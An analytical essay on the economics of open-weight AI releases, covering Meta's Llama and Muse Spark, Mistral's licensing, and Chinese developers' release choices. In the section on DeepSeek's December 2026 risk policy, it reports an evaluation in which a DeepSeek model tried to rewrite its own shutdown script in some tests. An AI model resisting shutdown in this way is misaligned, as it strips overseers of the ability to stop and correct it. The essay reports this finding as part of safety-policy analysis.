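Habibi also looked for improvements made outside Meta after the company released the first Llama model to researchers in February 2023. The study compared activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by about 6,400 language-model researchers who did not work at Meta and about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to the programmers', depending on the method and the period. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after Llama, which could explain some of this, but Habibi still found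 a smaller increase using only data from before GPT-4's release.

The release probably encouraged research, though Habibi makes no strong causal claim. It is harder to say whether Meta gained much from it. GitHub activity is a crude measure of useful work, and only academics clearly increased their contributions to public projects. A developer benefits only from improvements it can use in its own products.

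In Habibi's economic model of the decision, a company can either charge outsiders for access to its AI model or publish it and let them help improve it, which makes the company's own products more profitable. The company publishes only if its lead over the best open model is below a certain threshold. Medium-sized companies are the most willing to publish. A company with few products of its own has little use for a better model and prefers the revenue from selling access, while one that owns most of the possible products does so much of the improvement itself that outside help adds little.

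### Keeping customers who could leave

A developer gains from wide adoption only if some users eventually pay it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models published on Hugging Face by August 2026. The count shows a great deal of interest in Qwen, but it doesn't measure how many of the people who published those versions pay Alibaba to host Qwen.

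Xu and colleagues study how an established developer can use openness and price to keep a customer that builds an app on the developer's model. In the first period the customer has no other supplier, and in the second a new developer offers a competing model at a low price. Openness here includes documentation and tools as well as weights. It makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more, but it also makes the competing model easier to adopt, because some of the tools and know-how work with both.

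What holds the customer back is experience that is useful only with the first model. Xu and colleagues call the strength of this effect k. The customer stays if k multiplied by its first-period use is at least as large as the first developer's openness. As k rises, the developer's best strategy changes:

| Strategy | k | First-period price | Openness, share of maximum | Customer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
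| Harvest | Below 0.19 | High | 100% | Switches |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | High | 21% to 28% | Stays |
| Dominate | Above 0.24 | Low | 76% or more | Stays |

The numbers come from one set of illustrative values in the paper, not from a real company. With Harvest, the developer expects to lose the customer, so it opens fully and charges as much as it can in the meantime. With Defend, it withholds information that would help the customer leave. With Dominate, it cuts its price so that the customer uses the model heavily, and the resulting experience keeps the customer from leaving even though the developer is fairly open.

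The analysis concerns an incumbent's openness and assumes that the competing models are equally capable, so it cannot show whether a trailing developer should use an open release to attack a leader. It does help with the adoption term. A is small if what users learn from a free model works just as well with any other, because they can leave as soon as something better appears. Harvest also suggests that a developer has less reason to hold back when it expects to lose its customers anyway, as trailing companies often do.

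### Why a developer closes as it catches up

The release inequality gives a more exact prediction if both L and R depend on how the market's profit is divided. Let M be the total profit that a release would destroy, and let s be the share of it that the developer would have earned with a closed model. The developer loses sM and its competitors lose (1 − s)M. If each dollar they lose is worth r to the developer, and G stands for the other three gains together, it should publish when:

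G + r(1 − s)M > sM

or, rearranged:

s < (G/M + r) / (1 + r)

For the advertising company, G is $200 million, M is $2 billion and r is 0.05, so the limit is about 14 percent, or $286 million. It publishes if a closed model would earn less than that. For the access seller, G is $120 million and the limit is about 10.5 percent, or $210 million. It was keeping its model closed because it could earn $300 million from a closed model, but if it fell further behind and could earn only $150 million, it should publish.

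Catching up raises s, because customers will pay more for a model that is nearly as good as the leader's. A larger share of the profit that a release destroys is then the developer's own. Eventually s passes the developer's limit, and the developer should close its next model. Giving away a better model also destroys more profit, so M rises. If M doubles and G stays the same, the advertising company's limit falls from 14 percent to 9.5 percent. Strong closed models also compete with each other, so a developer that has nearly caught up can force the leader to cut prices without publishing anything.

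Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their analysis, a developer shares revenue with a company that adapts the developer's AI model for a particular use. If the AI model starts out weak, the developer often does best by partly opening it, because it needs the other company's improvements to have a product worth selling. The better the AI model's initial performance, the more the developer prefers to close it and charge for access.

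The prediction assumes that G does not grow as fast as M. It might for a chip company, because better free models could raise chip sales by more than the company could ever earn from selling access. The company would then have no reason to close its models. A government that pays for open releases could have the same effect. A developer can also sell its best model and publish weaker ones, which would have earned little anyway.

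A release can't be undone, so a developer that expects to catch up soon also has a reason to wait. Comparing only one year's profits therefore somewhat understates the benefit of keeping the model closed.

Meta's move from Llama to the closed Muse Spark fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that Meta had been trying to deny anyone profits. In Habibi's model, a company stops publishing once its lead over the best open model is large enough, even though it has no closed rival to harm.

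## Meta and Mistral: open release while behind

In 2023, Meta and the French startup Mistral were the best-known Western publishers of open weights, and both trailed OpenAI. Meta earned almost all its money from advertising, so it had little to lose by publishing a model, whereas Mistral sold only AI. Each company later kept its best model closed, then published a flagship again. These changes allow several tests of the prediction that developers close their models as they catch up.

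### Llama's releases and license

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. According to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed making it open, and Meta's lawyers warned that this could draw more attention from regulators. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, sided with LeCun when the company badly wanted talent and investor enthusiasm. Researchers had to apply for the weights and could not use them commercially, but someone leaked them online within about a week.

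Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with a license that let most businesses use it for free. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users on the day Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission. That rule covered Google, Apple and TikTok's owner, which compete with Meta for people's attention, but not OpenAI or the small hosting companies that would soon sell Llama by the token. The license therefore protected Meta's own business while leaving hosts free to push down the model's price.

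Zuckerberg also saw the exception as a possible source of income. On Meta's July 2023 earnings call, he said that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama, Meta should get a share of the revenue, though he did not expect that share to be large in the near term.

Meta was behind when it published these models, as Zuckerberg acknowledged. In his open letter of July 23, 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he described Llama 2 as comparable only to an older generation of models. He considered Llama 3 competitive with the most advanced models and expected Llama to lead the industry starting the following year. Meta published Llama 3.1 that day, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. By Raschka's measure, it was 71 days behind the best closed models. Zuckerberg did not suggest in the letter that Meta would stop publishing once it was ahead.

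Llama never took the lead. Meta published two Llama 4 models in April 2025, which were poorly received, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth. According to RedMonk, Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's, and never released Behemoth's.

### Why open release did not cost Meta revenue

Zuckerberg had explained Meta's position to investors well before the letter. On the April 2023 earnings call, he contrasted Meta with companies that sell cloud computing and want to keep their software to themselves. He said Meta would benefit if the rest of the industry used its tools, because Meta could then use other people's improvements. In February 2024, he added that open release helped Meta recruit researchers and took little away from its products, since turning a model into a product still required a lot of work and other open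 models would be available anyway.

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models "isn't our business model," so publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to pay for research, as it would for a closed provider. He also argued that AI was so competitive that Meta would not lose much of an advantage by giving away any one model. For both reasons, L in the release inequality was small for Meta.

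Zuckerberg's other main reason for open release was Meta's experience with Apple. Meta's apps run on iPhones, and he complained that Apple's fees and rules had limited what Meta could build. He did not want another company to have the same control over the AI that Meta's products would depend on. Merck paid for a public gene database for a similar reason.

The letter recognizes that open release would hurt a company that sells access, but it does not give that as a reason for releasing openly. Meta does have a direct interest in lower AI prices. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta's finance chief listed payments for other companies' AI tokens among the main reasons its expenses had grown.

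### Muse Spark, closed and then opened

Meta's first clear retreat from open release came in July 2025. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported Mark Zuckerberg's warning that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On that month's earnings call, he also gave a more commercial reason. Some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether releasing them would mainly help competitors.

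Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on April 8, 2026. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the expensive research group Meta set up after Llama 4. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind the top models from Anthropic at 53 and from Google and OpenAI at 57, and that Meta acknowledged weaknesses in coding.

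In July 2026, Meta began selling access to an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, for about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for their top models. Siegler's *Your AI Margin is Meta's Opportunity* quotes Zuckerberg explaining to Bloomberg that some other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins." This is his clearest public statement about rivals' profits, and he made it about a closed model. A company with a large advertising business can afford to undercut its rivals without releasing its model's weights. In The Information, Peers described Meta as a laggard apparently willing to spend a fortune subsidizing its model to take market share.

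Muse Spark 1.1 may also have contributed to that summer's price cuts. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, GPT-5.6 Luna was the only comparably intelligent model that cost less to run. OpenAI faced this cheap closed model from Meta as well as Kimi K3 when it cut its prices at the end of July.

Meta changed its policy again on August 10, when it announced Muse Glimmer, a small open model for personal computers. Meta had not released an open model for more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that these weights would follow "in coming weeks," but they had not appeared by early September.

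Meta kept the promise on October 15 by publishing the weights as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. It has 816 billion parameters, and seven platforms offered it on the first day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The license has "limited commercial terms" that let many, but not all, developers use the model for free. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a qualified return to openness, which seems right.

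Zuckerberg justified the return mainly in political terms. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on the day of the August announcement, he argues that a few companies should not control the most powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. He also asks the government to loosen restrictions on training data and on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Both changes would help Meta, so the essay is partly lobbying.

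Zuckerberg also writes in the essay that people want the most advanced models, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable." This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 letter. Meta had Muse Spark 1.2 to itself for at least 66 days, from the August promise to the October release. If he is right about the value of two months, Meta captured much of the model's potential earnings before giving it away. Chinese developers typically wait far less time before releasing their models.

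### How Mistral used openness to enter the market

Three French researchers, one from Google DeepMind and two from Meta, founded Mistral in April 2023. The company released Mistral 7B that September under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows almost any commercial use. In the announcement, Mistral said that open models could help build a credible alternative to "the emerging AI oligopoly." But it also hoped to become one of the leading companies itself. In a memo to its first investors, which the news site Sifted published, Mistral predicted that most of the value in generative AI would lie in the models themselves, because they were so hard to make. Given that belief, it would not have wanted models to become a commodity.

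A new company can gain by giving a model away because it has few customers to lose and needs people to try its product. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unknown startup could earn €3 million by selling access to a mediocre closed model. If it publishes the model instead, 20,000 businesses try it, and 100 of them later pay the startup for something else, such as a custom version or a better model. At a profit of €100,000 each, they bring in €10 million, so publishing is the better choice. Two years later, the startup is well known and its newest model could earn €50 million if closed. Publishing that model might attract another 100 paying customers, but they would bring in only €10 million, so the startup keeps it closed.

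Mistral moved through these stages in a few months. In December 2023, it published Mixtral, which matched or beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on most benchmarks in Mistral's own tests. Mixtral was still well behind GPT-4. In the same week, Mistral opened an API and began selling a better model, Mistral Medium, whose weights it kept private, and the free models served as advertising for the paid one.

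In February 2024, Mistral released Mistral Large, a closed flagship model, and announced a deal to sell it through Microsoft's cloud. In Mistral's tests, it ranked second to GPT-4 among models available through an API, and it cost 20 percent less than GPT-4 Turbo. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told Le Monde that the company would keep offering both open and closed models and that sales would pay for the costly research new models required.

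### Changes in Mistral's licenses

In 2024, Mistral also tried publishing weights while keeping the right to charge for them. It released Codestral, a coding model, in May and its new flagship, Mistral Large 2, in July. Anyone could download either model for research, but commercial use required a paid license.

Such a license prevents outside hosts from undercutting Mistral, because they cannot legally sell the model without its agreement.

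Mistral changed direction again in January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek published R1. It released Mistral Small 3 under Apache 2.0 and said it would gradually stop using the research license for its general-purpose models. But it kept the more capable Mistral Medium 3 closed that May. In December 2025, it released Mistral Large 3, a flagship with 675 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. Its flagship models had gone from closed to restricted to fully permissive in less than two years.

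*Open weights are quietly closing up* counts Mistral's varying conditions on commercial use as part of a general tightening of licenses. That describes 2024 well, but Mistral Large 3 had a more permissive license. Mistral has also continued to support open models publicly, and in July 2026 it signed an open letter against restricting them, as RedMonk notes.

### Europe's interest in independence

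Many European governments and businesses worry about depending on American suppliers for essential technology. A supplier could raise its prices, the American government could order it to cut off service, and American courts can require American companies to hand over data stored in Europe. Customers avoid most of these risks if they can run a model's weights on their own computers. Mistral's investor memo had already called the absence of a serious European competitor a major geopolitical issue.

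This demand helps Mistral in two ways. Open weights make its promise of independence believable, even to a customer who worries that an American company will buy Mistral. Some customers will also pay a European company for installation, support and custom training even when a better model is available elsewhere. In September 2025, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

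Openness alone would not secure this business, since a European bank can also download a Chinese model and run it in its own building. Meta's license gave Mistral some help, because from September 2024 it barred companies based in the European Union from using Llama models that process images as well as text, including all of Llama 4.

Independence also gives Mistral a reason to keep some models closed. If customers value a European supplier for its own sake, Mistral can charge for a model that would be hard to sell on capability and price alone.

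### Does catching up lead to closing?

The table compares seven decisions with the prediction that a developer publishes when it is well behind and closes as it catches up.

| Model | Terms | Position at release | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, February 2024 | Closed | Second to GPT-4 in Mistral's tests | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Open, with limits on the largest companies | 71 days behind | No |
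| Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | Downloadable, with a paid license for commercial use | Close to the leaders in Mistral's tests | Partly |
| Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | Closed | Well behind | No |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Open | Well behind | Yes |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Closed | Behind, but much closer than Llama 4 | Partly |
| Muse Spark 1.2, October 2026 | Open, with commercial limits | Behind | Yes |

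Llama 3.1 is the clearest failure. Meta published it when the company was about as close to the frontier as it had ever been, and expected to keep publishing after it took the lead. Two years later, Meta kept a model closed even though it still trailed. The difference seems to be that Meta had become interested in selling access. Catching up raises the cost of publishing only if the developer can make money from a closed model, and in 2024 Meta was barely trying to. By July 2026, Zuckerberg was telling investors about "a large enterprise opportunity," with APIs first on the list of things to sell. But the decision to close may have led to the business, since he told Bloomberg that Meta was building its first serious API because the model was not open.

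Mistral Medium 3 is also an exception to the pattern of open release while behind, but for a different reason. Mistral was well behind the leaders, and DeepSeek had already published strong models for free, but Mistral could still find customers for a closed model. A developer's share of the profit depends on its reputation, location and support as well as its test scores.

Rising costs are the main alternative explanation for closing models. Mensch gave this reason, and Meta's spending grew sharply. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta invested $31.1 billion, mostly in computing infrastructure, which left only $784 million of free cash flow. *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) reported in January that Meta might invest as much as $135 billion that year while racing to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But costs cannot explain why Meta then published Muse Spark 1.2, because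 it was still spending heavily.

Competition from other open models explains that reversal better. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a week after Meta started charging for Muse Spark 1.1, and K3 ranked above every model Meta had at the time. Once K3's weights were public, a closed Muse Spark was worth less, so Meta had less to lose by publishing its own. In October, Meta claimed only to have the most capable American open model, which implies that a Chinese one was better. Mistral's return to permissive licensing right after DeepSeek-R1 could have the same cause. Neither company has given this as its reason, and Meta had hoped since April to open later versions of Muse Spark. Still, both sequences fit Habibi's finding that a developer's lead over the best open model is what matters. They suggest that a trailing company may reopen its models once another company's open release has destroyed most of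 the profit that keeping them closed was meant to protect.

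## Chinese developers and the Chinese state

Most of the open models that weakened Meta's and Mistral's case for closed models came from China. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba run different businesses and release their models on different terms, and they had been doing so for some time before China's president publicly backed open models in July 2026. These differences and the timing count against the view, held by some observers, that a single national strategy is behind the releases.

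### DeepSeek's reasons

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He rarely speaks in public. His fullest public explanation of open release is a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Liang said that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that even OpenAI could not prevent others from catching up. In his view, DeepSeek's real protection was a team that kept learning. He called open release "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one," and said that the company lost nothing by publishing, which earned it respect and appealed to researchers who like to see others build on their work.

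The interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed models. Liang replied that DeepSeek would not, because a strong technical ecosystem came first. He hoped other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models so it could concentrate on research.

DeepSeek had already started a price war by then, but with Chinese rivals. In May 2024, it priced its V2 model at about one yuan per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response. Liang said this surprised him, and that DeepSeek had only added a small margin to its costs. He might have said so even if it were untrue, but DeepSeek's later prices support his account, since outside hosts typically undercut it by only 10 percent. A company that charges close to cost has little profit to lose by publishing, so L in the release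 inequality is small.

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, under the MIT license and let other developers train their models on its outputs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for API access, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. On the same day, Liang attended a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang, where he sat among academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Officials must have invited him before R1 made the company famous abroad, so they clearly knew about DeepSeek already, but the invitation does not show that they had any say in how it released its models.

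In July 2026, a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors circulated online. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. In the excerpts that The Low Down published as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says he doesn't think model developers can keep most of the profit from AI. He says there are too many of them, and the gaps between them are a matter of time and cost, so "there won't be windfall profits." If he believes this, he has little reason to give up revenue to deny OpenAI monopoly profits, because he would expect competition to remove them anyway.

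DeepSeek now has more revenue to protect than it did in 2024. Liang told the investors that a few hundred million dollars from business customers this year would bring the company close to a net profit. He also said that selling API access could support a listed company if research stalled. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs its MIT-licensed models on its own machines, so these customers must be paying for tokens. DeepSeek also has outside shareholders. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, according to a transcript introduction published by Sinocism (2026).

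### The Kimi K3 release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, in its apps and through its API. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 896 blocks called experts, but it uses only 16 experts at a time. This makes each token much cheaper to produce than the model's total size suggests. In its launch announcement, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance.

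The table's prices and coding scores come from Handy AI's *Model Drop*. The cost per task comes from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* and is for Artificial Analysis's general index, with every model at its highest reasoning setting.

| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input / output price, per million tokens | $3 / $15 | $10 / $50 | $5 / $30 |
| Cost per index task | $0.95 | $2.75 | $1.04 |
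| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Program Bench | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |

K3 was about level with the leaders on two of the coding tests and behind on the third. It also ranked first on a leaderboard where developers compare two models' attempts at the same web page. Its tokens cost about half as much as Sol's, but it was only 9 percent cheaper per task, which suggests it needed considerably more tokens.

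Moonshot's previous model, K2.7, cost $0.95 and $4.00. K3's prices were more than three times as high, which would be a strange choice for a company that mainly wanted to lower AI prices.

Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27. Until then, nobody outside the company could inspect the model or run it independently, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot released the weights that day as a 1.56-terabyte download, as Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Seven hosts were already offering K3 on OpenRouter, up from one at launch.

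Most of the seven charged the same as Moonshot. The license may help explain this. K2's license only required large commercial users to display the model's name in their products. Under K3's license, any company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. Moonshot can therefore ask the larger hosts for a share of their revenue, and it can refuse a host that would undercut it. Hosting such a big model is also expensive, so prices might have stayed close together even without the license.

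### Why a developer short of chips wants other hosts

Within days of the launch, before releasing the weights, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not meet demand, though it kept the API open. Interconnects notes that Chinese developers could previously devote much of their computing power to training because they had fewer customers. American export controls limit their access to advanced chips, so a popular model forces them to choose between serving customers and training the next model.

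A shortage of chips greatly reduces the profit a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. In an example with invented figures, meeting all demand for a new model takes 10,000 chips. Each chip earns $10,000 a year after costs while the developer is the only seller, but $4,000 once the weights are public and other hosts compete. A developer with plenty of chips loses half its customers to those hosts, while one with only 2,000 chips to spare keeps them all in use, because the other hosts are serving customers it had no room for.

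| $ millions a year | 10,000 chips | 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if closed | 100 | 20 |
| Profit if open | 20 | 8 |
| Profit lost by publishing (L) | 80 | 12 |

If the other hosts pay the second developer $1,000 for each of the 8,000 chips they use, it gets back another $8 million, so publishing costs it only $4 million a year. The example somewhat understates the profit from staying closed, because a company with more customers than chips can raise its price. But customers the company turns away may settle on a competitor's model and never return.

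This explains why Moonshot would want other companies to host its model, but not why it would let everyone download it. Anthropic sells its closed models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and a Chinese developer could seek similar private deals. But such deals are probably harder for a Chinese startup to get, and open weights reassure foreign customers, who can run the model without sending data to China. Moonshot's license is a compromise that lets anyone have the weights but requires the biggest hosts to negotiate.

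Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers limited chip access one of several reasons Chinese startups publish their models' weights. The startups also saw how much attention DeepSeek received, and they need to attract investors and staff.

### Alibaba's flagship models

Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it has more to sell alongside its Qwen models than DeepSeek or Moonshot does. It has usually published its small and medium-sized models and sold the largest ones only through its cloud. It published Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters in September 2024, then kept the stronger Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025. It made an exception that April, when it published the 235-billion-parameter flagship of its Qwen3 series. In September 2025, it released the even larger Qwen3-Max only through an API.

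Cloud sales help explain why Alibaba releases some Qwen models openly but withholds its flagships. Developers who learn to use a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it, or pay for a more capable version. This benefit is strongest in China, since customers elsewhere can run the same weights on Amazon's cloud. Alibaba has more to lose by releasing its largest models. Outside hosts typically charge 83 percent less than Alibaba for its open models, so it probably couldn't keep charging much for access to a flagship after publishing the weights.

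Soon after K3 appeared, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Interconnects describes this as a major change for a company that had kept its largest models closed. As with Meta's reversal, one explanation is that K3 had reduced what Alibaba could earn from a closed flagship. Alibaba has also continued to release smaller models. TechNode reported on December 4 that the company had published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B.

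Politics may also explain Alibaba's announcement, which came on the weekend of July 18, two days after the K3 launch and one day after Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source. The timing does not establish which of these mattered more, or whether Alibaba had already decided.

### What the state has endorsed

Xi said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" (Webster's translation). Interconnects interprets this as a direct commitment to open models and a sign that the Chinese government does not see serious danger in current ones.

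Webster gives a more cautious reading. Xi offered four views on international AI development, and followed the one on openness with a call for countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability." Xi also asked for better measures against loss of control as AI advances. Chinese policy regularly pairs development with security, and Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance them for open models. This reading seems better, because news reports that same month described meetings about limiting overseas access to China's top models, which would make little sense if the government had settled the question.

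Official support for open source long predates the current models. The phrase Xi used goes back to the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, where it referred to sharing software and technology more broadly. China's 2021 five-year plan encouraged companies to open their source code. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which called for open-source AI projects with international influence and suggested that universities give students credit for contributing to them.

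These plans give the state several reasons to favor open models, which spread AI through the Chinese economy and make Chinese technology familiar abroad. Open models can also help Chinese chipmakers, because when a developer adapts a free model to Huawei's chips, other companies have a reason to buy the chips. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic hardware industry.

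The Chinese government could stop the releases, so Webster infers from its inaction that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably risky. He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change their minds, since identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organize online in China. He thinks a growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese targets is more likely to sway them.

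### DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

In an earlier document about its models, DeepSeek wrote that it publicly released all model weights under the MIT license. But on December 3, 2026, it posted a 12-page risk policy that makes release depend on what a model can do.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best open model and with the leading closed models, then assigns one of three tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews describe the conditions for publishing weights:

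| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

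A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. A model falls under the strictest tier it reaches in any area. For example, a model that is poor at hacking but as persuasive as the best closed models would count as L3, and DeepSeek could not publish it without showing the safety margin.

Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect the company's own website and API, because those filters do not come with the weights. ChinaTechNews reports that in a November evaluation by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of tests with filters and 40 percent without them. For L2 models, DeepSeek also has to consider releasing in stages and should favor safety measures that still work after release, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidx.

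A company behind the leader can easily release a model that trails the best open one in every risk area, but this does little to reduce the leader's profit, because customers already have something better for free. A release usually has to be better than existing open models to lower the leader's price. Because coding skill overlaps with hacking skill, such a model will often fall into L2 or L3.

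An L2 model can still take plenty of business from the leaders. At launch, Kimi K3 was much closer to the best closed models in general capability than in exploiting software flaws. A DeepSeek model with the same profile would have been L2 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek could have published it with the committee's approval. The strictest conditions would apply only once the model caught up with the leaders in one of the four areas.

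The tiers also depend on other developers' progress. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that was L2 can become L1 without changing. The threshold for L3 rises when the closed leaders improve quickly, so DeepSeek can publish more. If they slow down, DeepSeek reaches L3 sooner and may have to keep more of its work closed.

DeepSeek approves online services and weights separately, so it can sell a model through its API after deciding that the weights are too dangerous to publish. It would then be the only seller of a model that matched the closed frontier in at least one area, just when keeping the model closed was most profitable. The safety rule and the commercial incentive would therefore both favor withholding the weights.

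Outsiders will have trouble telling which one decided the matter, because DeepSeek set no numerical limits and did not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. The ethics committee will have at least seven members from teams including safety, product and operations, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek did promise to give its reasons for each release in the model's documentation. It also said it remains committed to open weights, and nothing so far suggests that the policy is a pretext for closing its models.

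### A national plan or company decisions?

The Chinese state may be using open models to reduce American companies' profits, or Chinese companies may have chosen to publish their models for their own reasons and the state endorsed the practice once it was already working.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and has visited several Chinese developers, argues for the second reading. He thinks most of them, like OpenAI and Anthropic, want to build the best model they can, and that they published their models because they needed users and attention. He says there was very little Chinese policy on open-source AI for a long time, and he knew of no senior leader who had commented on it publicly before Xi's speech. The plans of 2017 and 2025 show more official interest than Lambert suggests, but they support open source in general terms and do not tell any company to publish its best model.

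Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese developers started by building on Meta's Llama, so they first learned open-weight development from an American company. Kevin Xu, who used to work on GitHub's international expansion, argues in Interconnect's *Chinese Open Source* that most Chinese developers' openness grew naturally out of an open-source community that had been maturing for years. He treats DeepSeek as a possible exception because it came out of a hedge fund and had no business model.

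The AI Plus plan and Xi's speech are the best documentary evidence for a national plan. They show that the state wants Chinese open-source projects to have influence abroad, but neither mentions American profits. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, come a little closer to doing so. Wu (2025), in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, praises DeepSeek for breaking a monopoly, but the monopoly was over high-end computing power, and DeepSeek broke it by training and running models cheaply. Both this article and *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the same issue of the academy's journal, appeared soon after R1 and treat DeepSeek as an example to learn from, which would be odd if DeepSeek had been carrying out an existing plan.

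State funding offers little support for the first reading either. The national AI investment fund put one billion yuan into DeepSeek's funding round, only about 2 percent of the total, and Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent." ChinaTalk sensibly warns against taking his remark literally, since the Communist Party can pressure a company without owning much of it.

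The companies' terms are harder to reconcile with a plan to cut American profits, because a government with that goal would want the best models to be free and every host to compete on price. Instead, Alibaba sold its largest models only through its own cloud for much of this period, and Moonshot more than tripled its prices and restricted large hosts.

The second reading therefore explains the releases up to July 2026 much better, but it may explain later ones less well. After Xi's speech, a company that stops publishing its models has to consider how that will look, and officials can value the damage to American companies even if they never planned it. Webster raises this possibility himself, noting that cheap Chinese models threaten the American companies' high prices while Washington is trying to hold China back with chip controls. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise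 Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 two days after its launch, describing it as close to the world's leading closed models.

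## Telling rent denial from other motives

An open release that competes with a leader's product lowers the leader's profits whether or not the developer intended it, so falling prices and worried investors are not evidence of a plan. Establishing rent denial requires evidence that the developer wanted the leader to lose money and that this affected its decision to publish.

### Other reasons to publish

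Trailing developers have at least seven other reasons to publish their weights:

- Free weights bring adoption and a reputation, and some users later pay. Z.ai, which publishes its flagship models under the MIT license, took in 724 million yuan in 2025. About 74 percent came from installing models on customers' own systems, according to 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026).
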